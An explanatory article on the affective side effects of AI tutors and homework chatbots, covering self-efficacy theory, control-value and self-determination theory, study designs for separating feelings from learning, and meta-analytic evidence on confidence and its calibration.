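# How AI Tutors Affect Students' Attitudes, Self-Efficacy and Persistence

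## What counts as an affective side effect?

An affective side effect is a change in a learner's emotions, attitudes, self-efficacy or persistence, caused by a tool that people build or judge for something else. AI tutors and homework assistants explain topics, check answers or solve problems outright, and developers and researchers mostly judge them by correct answers and test scores. But using one may also change how a student feels about a subject, how capable she believes she is and how long she keeps at a hard problem.

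Take an invented student, Ines, who is fifteen and starts using a chatbot for her algebra homework in September. By December her homework marks have gone from a C to a B+. She thinks she is getting better at algebra, and she no longer feels sick on the evening before a test. In class, though, where she has no chatbot, she looks at a long equation for half a minute and leaves the line blank. In September she would have filled half a page with wrong attempts. She still plans to drop mathematics as soon as the school lets her. Her parents could call the term a success or a failure depending on whether they looked at her marks, her confidence or her blank lines. (Whether the chatbot caused any of this is a further question, since a good deal else happens to a fifteen-year-old in a term.)

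### Emotion, attitude, self-efficacy and persistence

An emotion is a passing state, like the sick feeling before a test. In *Control-Value Theory*, the psychologist Reinhard Pekrun (2024) uses the term "achievement emotions" for emotions about activities and results that people judge by a standard of competence. Examples include boredom during an exercise, anxiety about the next exam and shame about the last one. An emotion can come and go without changing anything else. Ines may feel relieved that her homework took ten minutes and still have the same opinion of algebra.

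An attitude toward a subject is a learner's settled like or dislike of it, including interest, enjoyment, anxiety and belief in the subject's worth. Enjoyment and anxiety can be either emotions or parts of an attitude, depending on how long they last. Nervousness before a test is an emotion, while dreading mathematics for years is part of an attitude. A student can get top marks in chemistry, know that she is good at it and still want to drop it. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, distinguish interest from value, because people willingly do things that they find worthwhile but don't enjoy. A trainee nurse may feel that way about statistics. Attitudes also vary by subject. According to Pekrun, students' enjoyment of mathematics is almost uncorrelated with their enjoyment of languages, and the same is true of anxiety,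 so a general questionnaire about "school" could miss a change in attitude toward one subject.

Self-efficacy is a learner's belief that he or she can succeed at a specific kind of task. The psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the term in *Self-efficacy* (1977), where he separated this belief from the expectation that an action will bring a result. A student may be sure that an hour of practice a day would raise his mark but equally sure that he could never keep it up. He has a high outcome expectation and low self-efficacy, and Bandura argued that the outcome expectation won't get him to practise. The distinction is especially useful for AI tools, because a student can have a high outcome expectation, fully confident that using a chatbot will produce the right answer, while doubting that she could solve a single equation herself. Bandura also thought a single overall rating was too crude,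 and wanted researchers to record how hard a task people believe they can manage, how far the belief extends to other tasks and how well it survives a setback.

Persistence is continued effort on a difficult task when giving up is possible. Unlike the other three, it is a behavior, so an observer can count it. Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people arithmetic and reading problems with a skip button and no penalty for wrong answers. They treat a high skip rate (the share of problems a person skips) as a sign of low persistence, and they regard skip rate as independent of ability. That seems a little too strong, since some people skip problems they correctly judge they can't do. Still, unlike a wrong answer, a skip shows that the person chose not to answer the problem.

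Bandura expected people with more self-efficacy to persist longer, but only if they had the necessary skill and a reason to try. Otherwise, either can easily occur without the other. A confident student might skip a worksheet because skipping it has no consequences, while a student with no confidence might work for an hour because her father is sitting at the table.

### Where self-efficacy comes from

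In Bandura's scheme, people judge what they can do from four sources of information: their own successes and failures, the successes they see in others, persuasion, and their physical state. His evidence came from people being treated for phobias, but education researchers later applied the scheme to the classroom. *The Sources of Self-Efficacy* (Hendricks, 2016), for instance, applies it to music teaching. An AI tutor can influence all four sources, though not equally well.

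Mastery experience, meaning one's own success, is the strongest source of self-efficacy. Successes raise self-efficacy and repeated failures lower it, especially when the failures come early. An occasional failure that the learner later overcomes can help, because it teaches her that effort works. Success at something easy adds little. Success also adds less when the learner credits it to outside help, which she is more likely to do the more help she gets. Bandura still favoured treatments that gave patients a great deal of support at first, then withdrew it, and ended with patients coping by themselves. A tutor could follow the same plan by giving less help as the student improves. If a chatbot supplies the full solution every time, the student never reaches the stage of working alone.

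Whether such a chatbot would raise or lower Ines's self-efficacy is harder to predict. Bandura's account implies little gain if she credits the chatbot for her B+, but the gain could be large if she credits herself, because he also held that people read success with little effort as a sign of ability. Her confidence therefore depends a good deal on whom she credits, and her parents may learn very little from it about what she can do alone. Calibration, the match between a learner's stated chance of success and her actual success rate without help, is separate from her level of confidence.

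Seeing other people succeed is a weaker source of self-efficacy than one's own success. Bandura reports that fearful people gain more from watching someone overcome a difficulty through effort than from watching an expert succeed easily, and that watching someone similar to themselves helps more. A chatbot's finished solution is close to the least useful demonstration, because it appears in seconds without a false start and doesn't come from someone like the student. A tutor could instead show a worked example in which a student of the same age makes a mistake and corrects it.

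Persuasion is the easiest source of self-efficacy for software to use, since praise takes only a line of text, but its effects are the least lasting. Bandura warns that raising people's expectations without arranging for them to succeed will probably lead to failures, which discredit the persuader and leave people with less self-efficacy than before. Encouragement is more effective when it comes with help that makes success likely.

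Learners also judge their chances from their bodily states, so a tense learner with a pounding heart takes the tension as evidence that she is about to fail. Software can affect this tension only indirectly, for example by letting her make mistakes with nobody watching.

### Control, value and three needs

Pekrun's control-value theory also uses self-efficacy to explain emotions. In this theory, students' feelings about schoolwork depend on two judgements. Perceived control is how far they think they can influence the work and its result. Perceived value is how much the work or its result matters to them, whether for its own sake or for what it leads to. A student who feels able to do the work and finds it interesting will tend to enjoy it. If she cares about the work but meets an obstacle she can't remove, she gets angry. If the work has no value to her, she gets bored, which can happen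 when it is far too easy or far too hard.

In Pekrun's account, the strength of a student's anxiety is roughly how likely she thinks failure is multiplied by how bad the failure would be. If either is zero, she feels no anxiety. The formula stops working near certainty, because a student who is sure she will fail feels hopeless rather than anxious.

This makes a drop in anxiety hard to interpret. Ines may feel calmer before tests because she now expects to pass. She may also have stopped caring about algebra after watching a machine do it in two seconds, or have given up on passing. Her anxiety score would fall in each case, but only the first is a good outcome. The two judgements can also be about different things. A chatbot gives Ines a lot of control over whether her homework gets done, but perhaps none over how she does in the exam.

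Pekrun's theory is about what students feel. Self-determination theory, which Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed, is about why they want to learn at all. On this theory people are inclined to learn and grow, but the inclination needs support for three psychological needs:

- **Autonomy** is a sense of initiative and ownership in what one does.
- **Competence** is the feeling of mastery, that one can succeed and improve. It is broader than self-efficacy, which concerns a specific kind of task.
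- **Relatedness** is a sense of belonging and connection, which grows when others show respect and care.

In applying the theory to teaching, Ryan and Deci class giving a stuck student a hint as supporting autonomy and telling students the answer as controlling. This classification may not carry over to a chatbot. A teacher who volunteers the answer takes away the student's chance to solve the problem, but Ines asked for the answer, and she might find a program controlling if it refused. Ryan and Deci do, however, distinguish control from structure, by which they mean clear goals, consistent rules and informative feedback. A teacher can provide structure without pressuring anyone. On that view, a tutor that withholds answers could still support autonomy if the student understands and accepts the reason.

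Relatedness is the need that software seems least suited to meet. A program can produce warm sentences, but students need connection with someone who cares, and they may not believe that a program does. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) raise this doubt in the title of their paper, *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*

### Three kinds of tool

The term "AI tutor" covers programs that have little in common, so there is no reason to expect the same side effects from all of them. One exercise shows the differences: finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0.

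Rule-based tutoring software, which researchers call intelligent tutoring systems, predates chatbots by decades. *SocraticRepair* (2026) describes the usual design as a combination of subject knowledge, a model of the learner and a strategy for choosing the next step. Cognitive Tutor, a system from the 1990s, contained hand-written rules for each small step of a solution, according to *DeepTutor* (2026). For the exercise above, one rule might be that a parallel line has the same slope as the original, here 2/3. The program compares what the student types with its rules, so it can flag the exact step if she enters a slope of 2. Many systems also continually estimate the chance that she has mastered each skill. The drawback is that experts have to write new rules for every topic, which is laborious.

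An answer-giving assistant is a general chatbot that gives full solutions on request. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce fluent replies on almost any subject. Given the exercise, it returns 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 with the working. Grace Liu and her co-authors describe current assistants as optimised for instant and complete responses.

A guarded tutor usually runs on the same kind of language model but is instructed to give hints and questions and to withhold answers. The clearest published example is in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues that prints the instructions for two high-school mathematics tools. For GPT Tutor, the guarded one, the researchers supplied the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, and told the model never to reveal the full solution. It was to ask for the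 student's own work before helping. On the parallel-line exercise, it was to begin by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. The researchers also told it to be encouraging and to tell students they could solve the problem. In Bandura's terms, this is persuasion supported by some arrangement for success.

Their other tool, GPT Base, is an answer-giving assistant, even though its instructions describe its goal as tutoring a student. They also tell the model to follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student can get the answer by asking for it. A product's name is therefore a poor guide to its kind, and a single product can even be both kinds. The study mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025 is a guarded tutor made with written instructions of this sort, and OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) says students can switch it on and off during a conversation.

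### Why "side effect"

The education scholar Yong Zhao makes the comparison with medicine in *What Works Can Hurt*. A drug that brings down a fever may also make the stomach bleed, and its packet has to carry a warning. A reading programme may raise children's scores and make them hate reading, but schools get no such warning. Zhao gives several reasons for such effects, and two fit homework assistants well. The first is that time is fixed, so copying a finished solution leaves Ines less time to get stuck and work her way out. The second is that the same product can help some people and harm others, as penicillin does.

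An effect is called a side effect because of what people aimed at or measured, not because it is small. If a company built a tutor to reduce students' fear of mathematics and judged it by that fear, a drop in fear would be the main effect. Most cases are less clear. OpenAI names "fostering curiosity" among the aims behind study mode, but for a school that judged it by exam marks alone, any change in curiosity would be a side effect, whether or not the school wanted it.

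An affective side effect can be good or bad, and the direction of the change doesn't settle which. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues collected essays from Swiss pupils for *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026). One pupil thought that AI could help students "gain confidence and keep learning a subject even when its hard", but in the same essay feared "false confidence and isolation". More confidence is a gain if it is accurate. Less persistence can be sensible when a problem is out of reach. Even anxiety can be useful because, as Pekrun notes, it can push students to work to avoid failing.

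Favero and colleagues go further and call it misalignment when AI replaces the effort through which students learn, because the tool then works against the purpose of education. This is a claim about what a tutor ought to do. To act on it, someone would have to define the intended effect on students precisely enough to serve as an alignment target, which is a property that an AI system's behaviour, or its effect on people, is meant to have.

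## How can an effect on feelings be separated from an effect on knowledge?

Ines's marks and her confidence rose in the same term, and either rise could explain the other. She may have become more confident because she learned some algebra. Or she may have stopped dreading algebra, worked harder and learned more. The difference matters to anyone building a tutor. If confidence only ever follows learning, the way to raise it is to teach well, and a separate target for confidence would add nothing.

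### Which comes first?

Researchers usually study how performance and self-efficacy affect each other by measuring both in the same students at two or more dates. They check whether earlier performance predicts later self-efficacy among students who began with equal self-efficacy, and whether earlier self-efficacy predicts later performance among students who began with equal performance. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a guide for physics education researchers, points out that ignoring earlier performance makes the effect of self-efficacy look larger than it is. Students who did well before tend to feel confident and also to do well again.

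A 2018 meta-analysis pooled 11 studies of this kind, with 2,688 people in total, and found that performance and self-efficacy each influenced the other. Students who performed one standard deviation (SD, the typical spread of scores among students) better at the first date had self-efficacy about 0.21 SD higher at the second. The effect of self-efficacy on later performance was only 0.07 SD, and it didn't appear among children.

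Performance had the stronger effect in those pooled studies, which all asked about self-efficacy before giving the test. *Self-efficacy and academic performance* (Talsma, Norris and Schuez, 2019) pooled studies that gave the test first. It again found influence in both directions, but now self-efficacy had the stronger effect. The order matters partly because a student who has just sat a test rates herself with it fresh in her mind, so her rating reflects better information about how she will do next time. Also, whatever researchers measure last at the first date is closest in time to the second date, which gives it an advantage as a predictor. The two-way influence seems fairly solid, but I wouldn't rely on any claim about which direction is stronger.

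Later work has not settled the matter. Sakellariou (2022), in *The reciprocal relationship between mathematics self-efficacy and mathematics performance*, followed American students from grade 9 to grade 11 and used instruments to try to remove the influence of hidden causes. An instrument shifts one variable and affects the other only through it. The instruments for mathematics achievement were a student's year of birth and whether the school was in a town or village. Among boys, achievement and self-efficacy affected each other, and achievement had the stronger effect, while among girls the evidence for either direction was weak. The instruments passed statistical tests, but a village school might affect confidence other than through achievement, for instance if students have fewer strong classmates to compare themselves with.

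Attitudes may behave differently from self-efficacy. *Testing the Reciprocal Effect between Value of Education, Time Investment* used a model that separates lasting differences between students from changes within each student. Achievement still predicted how much students later valued education, but the expected influence of valuing education on achievement disappeared.

Statistics alone may not show which of two related factors affects the other. Lee, Quiroz and Cripps (2026), in *How does academic performance affect self-efficacy?*, treat parent-rated achievement as a source of self-efficacy in Australian children. But they show that their model is mathematically equivalent to one in which the two merely vary together, so a good fit to the data can't confirm the direction they chose. *Statistically equivalent models with different causal structures* (2023) addresses the same problem in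 physics education and proposes experiments to resolve it. Researchers could raise students' self-efficacy, for example by introducing them to a similar student who had passed the course, and then see whether their interest in physics rises too.

Still, self-efficacy can't depend only on performance. In Sakellariou's data, boys and girls had practically equal mathematics scores, yet the boys' self-efficacy was about 0.19 SD higher in both grades. *A mismatch between self-efficacy and performance* (2020) reports that women in an American engineering programme tended to have lower self-efficacy than men despite earning higher marks. A tutor might also affect self-efficacy in ways that performance doesn't explain.

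### Total, mediated and direct effects

A tutor's total effect on self-efficacy includes every way the tutor changes it. Part of this effect may come through knowledge, as when a student becomes more confident because the tutor has taught them more algebra. This part is the mediated (or indirect) effect, and knowledge is the mediator. The rest is the direct effect, which *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* (Chetty and Imai, 2025) defines as the effect of a treatment while holding the mediator constant.

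Suppose a school gives a tutor to a random half of its pupils. By the end of the course the tutor has raised test scores by 0.20 SD and self-efficacy by 0.15 SD. Suppose also that one extra SD of score brings 0.40 SD of self-efficacy. The calculation is then:

- **Mediated effect:** 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 SD
- **Direct effect:** 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07 SD

On these figures, slightly more than half of the gain in self-efficacy comes from learning. The other 0.07 SD could come from the tutor's patience or the chance to make mistakes in private. It could also come from knowledge that the test missed, because the "direct" effect here includes any effect that doesn't pass through the test score.

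### Why the subtraction can fail

The school assigned the tutor at random, so 0.20 and 0.15 are fair estimates of its effects on knowledge and confidence. The 0.40 is less reliable because pupils' final knowledge was not randomised. It comes from comparing pupils with high and low scores, who differ in other ways. Encouraging parents, for example, may raise both a child's score and her confidence. If the true figure were 0.20 instead of 0.40, only 0.04 SD of the effect on confidence would come from the gain in knowledge, and the direct effect would be 0.11 SD. If it were 0.75, there would be no direct effect.

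Hidden causes like these usually make the figure too high, but an unreliable test can make it too low. The figure may also be too high for this kind of learning if pupils credit their progress to the tutor rather than to themselves.

Comparing only pupils with the same final score avoids the multiplication but has the same flaw, though it is harder to see. Suppose Ines got the tutor, her classmate Jonas didn't, and both scored 60. Jonas reached 60 without the tutor, so he probably had some advantage that Ines lacked, such as a liking for mathematics or a helpful older sister, and that advantage probably also makes him more confident. The comparison therefore matches tutored pupils with classmates who had more of these advantages, which makes the tutor's effect on confidence look worse than it was.

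Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains the problem using a similar case, weekly calculus quizzes. He also simulates an experiment in which the supposed mediator carries none of the effect, and the standard analysis attributes the entire effect to it.

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto nonetheless describe mediation analysis of a single standard experiment as the usual approach among applied researchers who want to identify mechanisms. In *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2019) found that 46.7% of the experimental articles they examined in three political science journals controlled for, or selected people by, something the treatment could have changed. They warn that this can bias results by any amount and in any direction. Analysing only the students who kept using a tutor is the same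 mistake, since the tutor's qualities affect who stays.

Measuring likely hidden causes before the course helps, but only with the causes the researchers thought of. Asking about them beforehand can also change how people react to the treatment, as Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) note in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. For example, a pupil who has just answered ten questions about fear of mathematics may not be in her usual mood when she starts using the tutor.

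*Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 199 online participants. One group got encouragement and hints first, and the answer only if they continued to struggle. The other group got the correct answer and an explanation straight away. The hints group rated the feedback as more encouraging (4.39 against 3.95 on a five-point scale) but scored lower on the final test (10.40 against 11.24 out of 20). Better learning can't explain why the hints group felt more encouraged, because they learned less. These overall differences between the groups are much firmer evidence than estimates of how much of the effect came through feelings and how much through knowledge.

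Cao and colleagues also estimate that the encouragement itself raised the hints group's scores by 0.22 points, but that other effects of the hints outweighed this gain. This estimate is much less certain because participants rated the encouragement after taking the final test, and those who sensed that the test had gone well may have remembered the feedback more favorably.

### Designs that do better

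One way to separate the two effects is to keep the teaching the same and vary only the tutor's manner. This is hard with human teachers but easy with a language model, and *The Future of Feedback* (2026) recommends experiments that vary the tone, timing and detail of AI feedback. In *Emotionally Enriched Feedback via Generative AI*, Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment with 425 students in a web design course, who wrote practice questions for each other and got AI comments on their drafts. Half of the students got neutral comments, and the rest got similar advice plus praise, encouragement and emojis.

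Students who received the warm comments were less angry (a median of 1.89 against 2.61), but both groups wrote questions of the same quality. This is roughly what a direct effect on feelings should look like, but the evidence is weak. Only 103 students took the survey on emotions, and the other seven emotions showed no significant difference. With eight emotions tested, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will differ significantly by chance, or somewhat less if the emotions rise and fall together. The warm comments were also nearly 50% longer, so tone was not the only difference.

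When two tools teach equally well, differences in learning can explain little of the average difference in students' feelings, so there is no need to subtract their effect. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) compared AI feedback that included slides and narration with fixed feedback from educators. Learning gains were equivalent, but participants rated the AI feedback higher for motivation and satisfaction. Because the two kinds of feedback differed in many ways, it is unclear which differences led to the higher ratings.

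A well-chosen comparison group can also keep researchers from attributing an effect to the wrong cause. Cen, Aleven and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Efficacy and Favorability Shape Learning from Tutoring Systems and Paper Practice*, compared practice in an intelligent tutoring system with practice on paper and found that the software had no significant advantage in self-efficacy. If they had compared the software with no practice, they might have credited it with a benefit of practising.

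Researchers can also ask about feelings before a student has learned anything, for instance after the tutor replies to her first attempt. Any difference then comes from the tutor's manner or reputation, though it may be gone an hour later. A more common compromise is to ask after the tutoring but before the test. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, did this with 400 adults who were learning to write equations for fencing problems, such as a dog yard with a gate. One group saw only the correct equation after each attempt, and a second also saw a general explanation. A third got the general explanation and, after an error, a personalised note about it. The fourth worked with a guarded tutor.

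This timing meant that the test couldn't affect anyone's answers, but the practice still could. The guarded tutor's group reported less frustration than the groups with explanations, but by then the tutor had helped them correct 64% of their errors. They may have felt better because of its manner or because they had just succeeded. They had also spent nearly twice as long on the task.

Comparing the other groups separates the two effects more clearly. People who got the personalised notes rated their feedback 4.77 out of 6 for helpfulness on average, while those who saw only the correct equation rated theirs 4.18. Their average scores on questions like the practised ones were 42% and 41%. Asher and colleagues hadn't planned to compare these two groups, but the result suggests that people can find feedback more helpful without learning more from it.

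Another approach is to compare students on topics they didn't practise. If a tutor teaches only algebra and pupils become more confident about geometry without getting better at it, the added confidence can't come from knowing more geometry. It could still come from knowing more algebra, since success in one topic can raise confidence in others. Asher and colleagues tested students on both practised and unpractised kinds of problem. The guarded tutor's group scored 0.24 SD higher than the groups with explanations on the practised kinds, but no better on the others. Separate confidence ratings for each kind would have shown whether confidence had spread further than skill.

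*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises an experiment by Meyer and colleagues that partly took this approach. They had 459 grade 10 pupils write an essay in English and then another on a different topic. Pupils who got AI feedback reported more motivation for future writing tasks (0.36 SD) and more positive emotions (0.34 SD) than pupils who got only a general instruction to revise. But someone who has learned to build an argument can use that skill on any topic, so changing the topic doesn't rule out that the feedback improved pupils' feelings by improving their knowledge.

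A follow-up some weeks after students stop using the tutor shows whether a feeling lasts, and it can also help separate that feeling from knowledge. If tutored students are still more confident after their advantage in test scores has vanished, their current knowledge can't explain their greater confidence. If they still have both advantages, the result is harder to interpret, because students who left the course with better skills will have had more successes since, and those successes may have raised their confidence.

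The most thorough design randomises a separate source of knowledge as well as the tutor. A school could assign the tutor by lottery and use a second, independent lottery to assign extra lessons with an ordinary teacher. Researchers could use the extra lessons to estimate how much a gain in knowledge raises confidence without the tutor, and use that estimate in place of the doubtful 0.40. They would still have to assume that knowledge from a teacher affects confidence in the same way as knowledge from software, and that the lessons raise confidence only by increasing knowledge.

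### What the measures miss

Even a perfectly designed study needs clear questions. The self-efficacy scale in Sakellariou's data asked students how confident they were of doing an excellent job on their mathematics tests and assignments. That was clear enough in 2009, but today a student could truthfully report high confidence about her assignments because she plans to do them with a chatbot. A researcher should ask her separately how sure she is of solving a given equation with the chatbot and with only pen and paper. If only the first answer rises, she has gained confidence in the tool.

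A student can enjoy a tutor and still dislike the subject, so attitudes toward the two also need to be separated. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, the guarded tutor raised interest in the session by 0.38 SD, but its effect on interest in the equations themselves was smaller, at 0.24 SD, and not statistically significant. Alsaiari and colleagues likewise measured anger at AI feedback rather than at the subject.

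Students may also change the standard by which they judge themselves. Ines might rate her algebra as "good" in September by comparing herself with her friends. If she rates it as "fair" in December, she may have lost confidence, or she may now be comparing herself with a program that answers in two seconds. In the second case, her rating has changed even though she expects to get just as much right as before. Showing her a specific problem and asking for her percentage chance of solving it makes this kind of shift less likely to affect her answer.

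Students may rate a new program highly at first simply because it is a break from worksheets. It helps to give the comparison group something equally new and to ask again once the program has become routine. Students may also want to please the researcher. After an hour with a cheerful tutor, a student can guess that the people asking about her confidence hope it has gone up. Anonymous answers reduce this pressure, as does having someone who didn't help build the tutor give a questionnaire that doesn't mention it.

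Measures of behaviour avoid some of these problems, but they reflect both motivation and ability. Skip rate has this weakness, and so does time, since a student may spend ten minutes on a problem because she is determined or because she is slow. Alsaiari and colleagues treated the time between receiving feedback and resubmitting as a sign of engagement. Students with the warm comments spent slightly less time on their own questions (a median of 71 seconds against 77), which could mean that they reflected less or found the advice easier to act on.

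The software's design can also produce behaviour that looks like persistence. Cao and colleagues counted the tasks on which people submitted three or more answers as an indicator of persistence. The hints group had more such tasks (2.1 against 1.5 out of 13), but they had to fail twice before seeing the correct answer, while the others saw it after one attempt. A fairer test would take the tool away, give everyone the same problems at a level each student had already shown they could manage, and leave everyone equally free to stop.

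### A checklist for readers

These questions will catch most of the problems in a study of this kind:

1. Did the researchers decide by lot who got the tool, and what did the other students do in the meantime?
2. Do the results include everyone in the draw, or only those who kept using the tool?
3. Is there a test of unaided performance alongside the measure of feelings?
4. If the researchers claim a direct effect, did they vary the tutor's manner on purpose, or did they only control for a final test?
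5. Did students report their feelings before the test or after it, and did anyone ask again weeks later?
6. Do the questions concern the subject or the tool, and do they say whether AI help is allowed?
7. Could skill, or the software's own rules, produce the behaviour that the researchers call persistence?
8. How many outcomes did the researchers test, and how many of the students answered?

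## Do AI tutors make students more confident, and is the confidence accurate?

Students who learn with AI usually report more confidence and motivation than those who learn without it. Ren, Stephens and Lee (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Learners’ Self-Efficacy*, pooled 23 studies from 2005 to early 2025 and found that AI raised self-efficacy by 0.76 SD on average. A gain of that size would move a student of average confidence above roughly 78% of the students without AI. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, found about the same gain in motivation (0.76 SD) across 42 studies with 6,059 participants. *A Meta-Review of AI-Powered Chatbots and Their Impact on Learning Outcomes*, which combines 12 earlier meta-analyses, puts the gain in affective outcomes at 0.61 SD.

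These numbers are suspiciously large. In the 2018 meta-analysis of performance and self-efficacy, students who performed one SD better had only 0.21 SD more self-efficacy later, so learning alone is unlikely to produce a gain of 0.76 SD. Either the tools also raise confidence in some other way or the figure is too high.

The results also vary widely around these averages. In Ren and colleagues' analysis, 16 studies found a significant rise in self-efficacy, five no clear change and two a significant fall. Fang and colleagues' prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably lie, runs from −0.69 to 2.22 SD. The same calculation on Ren and colleagues' figures gives −0.63 to 2.14 SD. If the true effects follow a bell curve, as both analyses assume, AI would lower confidence or motivation in about one setting in seven or eight. Fang and colleagues mention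 one such case, a ten-week study in which students who learned English with ChatGPT ended up less motivated than the comparison group.

The table shows the average gains for some of the subgroups, in SD, with the number of results in brackets.

| Group | Self-efficacy | Motivation |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.76 (23) | 0.76 (56) |
| University students | 0.81 (16) | 0.89 (43) |
| School pupils | 0.31 (5), not significant | 0.31 in primary (4), 0.36 in secondary (9) |
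| Shortest studies | 0.81 (6), under one month | 0.52 (17), up to four weeks |
| Longest studies | 0.73 (4), over three months | 0.46 (13), over eight weeks |

Only two of the self-efficacy studies used what Ren and colleagues class as an intelligent tutoring system, and the average gain in those two, 0.23 SD, was not statistically significant. A mathematics tutor for fifteen-year-olds is therefore likely to raise self-efficacy by much less than the overall average.

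### Why the averages are probably too high

Small studies often go unpublished unless their results are striking. Because of this publication bias, small studies in a meta-analysis tend to show larger effects than big ones, a pattern that Egger's test checks for. The test fell just short of significance in both reviews (p = 0.073 for self-efficacy and 0.057 for motivation), and both teams concluded that they had no clear evidence of publication bias.

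That is a generous reading, because the test often misses bias in a set as small as 23 studies, and several other figures also suggest bias. Giving most of the weight to the more precise studies in Ren and colleagues' set lowers the average gain in self-efficacy from 0.76 to 0.56 SD. *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes*, a meta-analysis of learning outcomes in general, reports an effect of 1.22 SD in small samples and 0.55 SD in large ones. Fang and colleagues' averages for short, medium and long courses are all well below their overall average, so the nine of their 56 results with no recorded duration must be far larger than the rest. Without those nine, the gain in motivation would be a little over 0.5 SD.

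Half a standard deviation would still be a large gain if the comparisons were fair. Fang and colleagues accepted any comparison group that studied similar material without generative AI, whether with a teacher or with other software. A student with a chatbot may get feedback at midnight, when her classmates can't get any, so part of the gain may come from having feedback at all. When Cen and colleagues gave their comparison group practice on paper, tutoring software had no significant advantage in self-efficacy.

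Both reviews also include experiments without random assignment. Fang and colleagues used only end-of-course scores because too few studies reported the statistics needed to adjust for earlier scores. If students in the AI class were already more enthusiastic, that difference counts as an effect of AI.

The wording of the questionnaire may matter even more for self-efficacy. Unless the questions rule out AI help, a student's answer mixes confidence in herself with confidence in the tool.

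Another criticism is that the studies are too short, so students may simply be enjoying something new. Of the 20 studies whose length Ren and colleagues could establish, 16 lasted three months or less. However, neither review found a significant difference between shorter and longer studies, and *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* reports the same for learning outcomes. If novelty explained most of the gain, longer courses should show much less of it. This evidence is not conclusive, because it compares different courses instead of following the same students over time. It also doesn't solve the questionnaire problem, because when students always have a chatbot, a four-month course provides no more information about their confidence without one than a four-week course does.

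### Two university courses

Christian Rojas, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, taught the same antitrust course to two back-to-back sections. He let the 29 students in the afternoon section use tools such as ChatGPT, trained them to do so, and required them to disclose their use. He barred the 28 students in the morning section from using AI and gave them advice on studying without it. Both sections took paper exams with no notes or technology. According to UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*, AI had no measurable effect on exam scores or final grades. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, Rojas reports that the AI section was significantly more confident than the other by the end of the semester, but he doesn't give the size of the difference.

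Rojas found that the students with AI were more confident than the other section, but the two sections expected similar grades and scored equally. The students with AI may have felt surer of the material without expecting to do any better in the exam. If so, their forecasts were no worse than their classmates', even though more confidence with equal scores looks like overconfidence.

Fifty-seven students are also too few to show that the two sections did equally well. A comparison of that size would reliably detect a difference in exam scores only if it were about 0.75 SD or more, and Rojas suspects he missed real gains, since the AI section scored slightly higher on almost everything. The difference in confidence could come from his enthusiasm for the experiment or, because he assigned whole sections, from the time of day or the mix of students. He chose the afternoon section for AI because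 it usually does slightly worse, which makes the study less likely to exaggerate the effect on grades but does little to prevent an exaggerated effect on reported confidence.

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) did randomise individual students in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*. Their tool for a discrete mathematics course reviewed students' written proofs and highlighted the weak steps. It also included a chatbot that asked guiding questions, though it would give the solution to a student who kept demanding it. Of the 148 students, 73 got the tool after the first midterm and 75 only after the second. Like Ines, the students who got the tool earlier did better on homework, averaging 99.6% against 96.6% between the two midterms, but their scores on the second midterm were not significantly higher.

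Chen and colleagues measured self-efficacy only at the start, so they can't show whether the tool raised it. Of the 19 students they interviewed who had used it, 11 said it had not significantly affected their confidence in their mathematical skills, and seven reported a slight increase. One student felt perhaps "more confident in the solution that I submitted" but wasn't sure about any change in personal ability. A general question about confidence would not distinguish confidence in a solution from confidence in one's own ability.

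Students who started the study with lower self-efficacy used both the chatbot and the proof reviewer more. Among students with the same earlier exam results, homework scores and use of the tool, each extra point of self-efficacy was associated with about three more points on the third midterm. Heavier chatbot use was associated with lower scores on that exam. By the final exam, the link with chatbot use had faded, and heavier use of the proof reviewer by students with low self-efficacy was associated with higher scores.

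Students chose how much to use the chatbot and the proof reviewer, so these results don't establish that the chatbot harmed unsure students or that the proof reviewer helped them. Someone who is lost in a course will probably both ask more questions and do worse in the exam. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for the third midterm when they replaced self-efficacy with students' scores on the previous midterm, which fits this explanation. They acknowledge that heavy chatbot use could be a cause or a consequence of low self-efficacy.

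### How to measure accuracy

To find out whether confidence is accurate, a researcher needs a forecast that an unaided test can prove right or wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives the standard picture of perfect calibration: when a person reports 70% confidence across many judgements, about 70% of them are correct. For students who learn with AI, the relevant forecast is about success without help, and the simplest measure is the average error:

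**bias = mean stated chance of success − actual unaided success rate**

Suppose Ines looks at ten equations and states her chance of solving each one with only pen and paper. Her answers average 0.8. She then solves five of the ten, a success rate of 0.5, so her bias is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. A positive bias means overconfidence, and a negative bias means underconfidence.

A tutor can change a student's confidence or her success rate. If Ines's stated chance of solving a problem rises from 0.6 to 0.8 during the term and her success rate rises from 0.4 to 0.6, she is still overconfident by 0.2. If her success rate falls while her confidence stays the same, she becomes more overconfident. For a student who states a chance of 0.4 but has a success rate of 0.6, some extra confidence would make her estimate more accurate even if she learned nothing.

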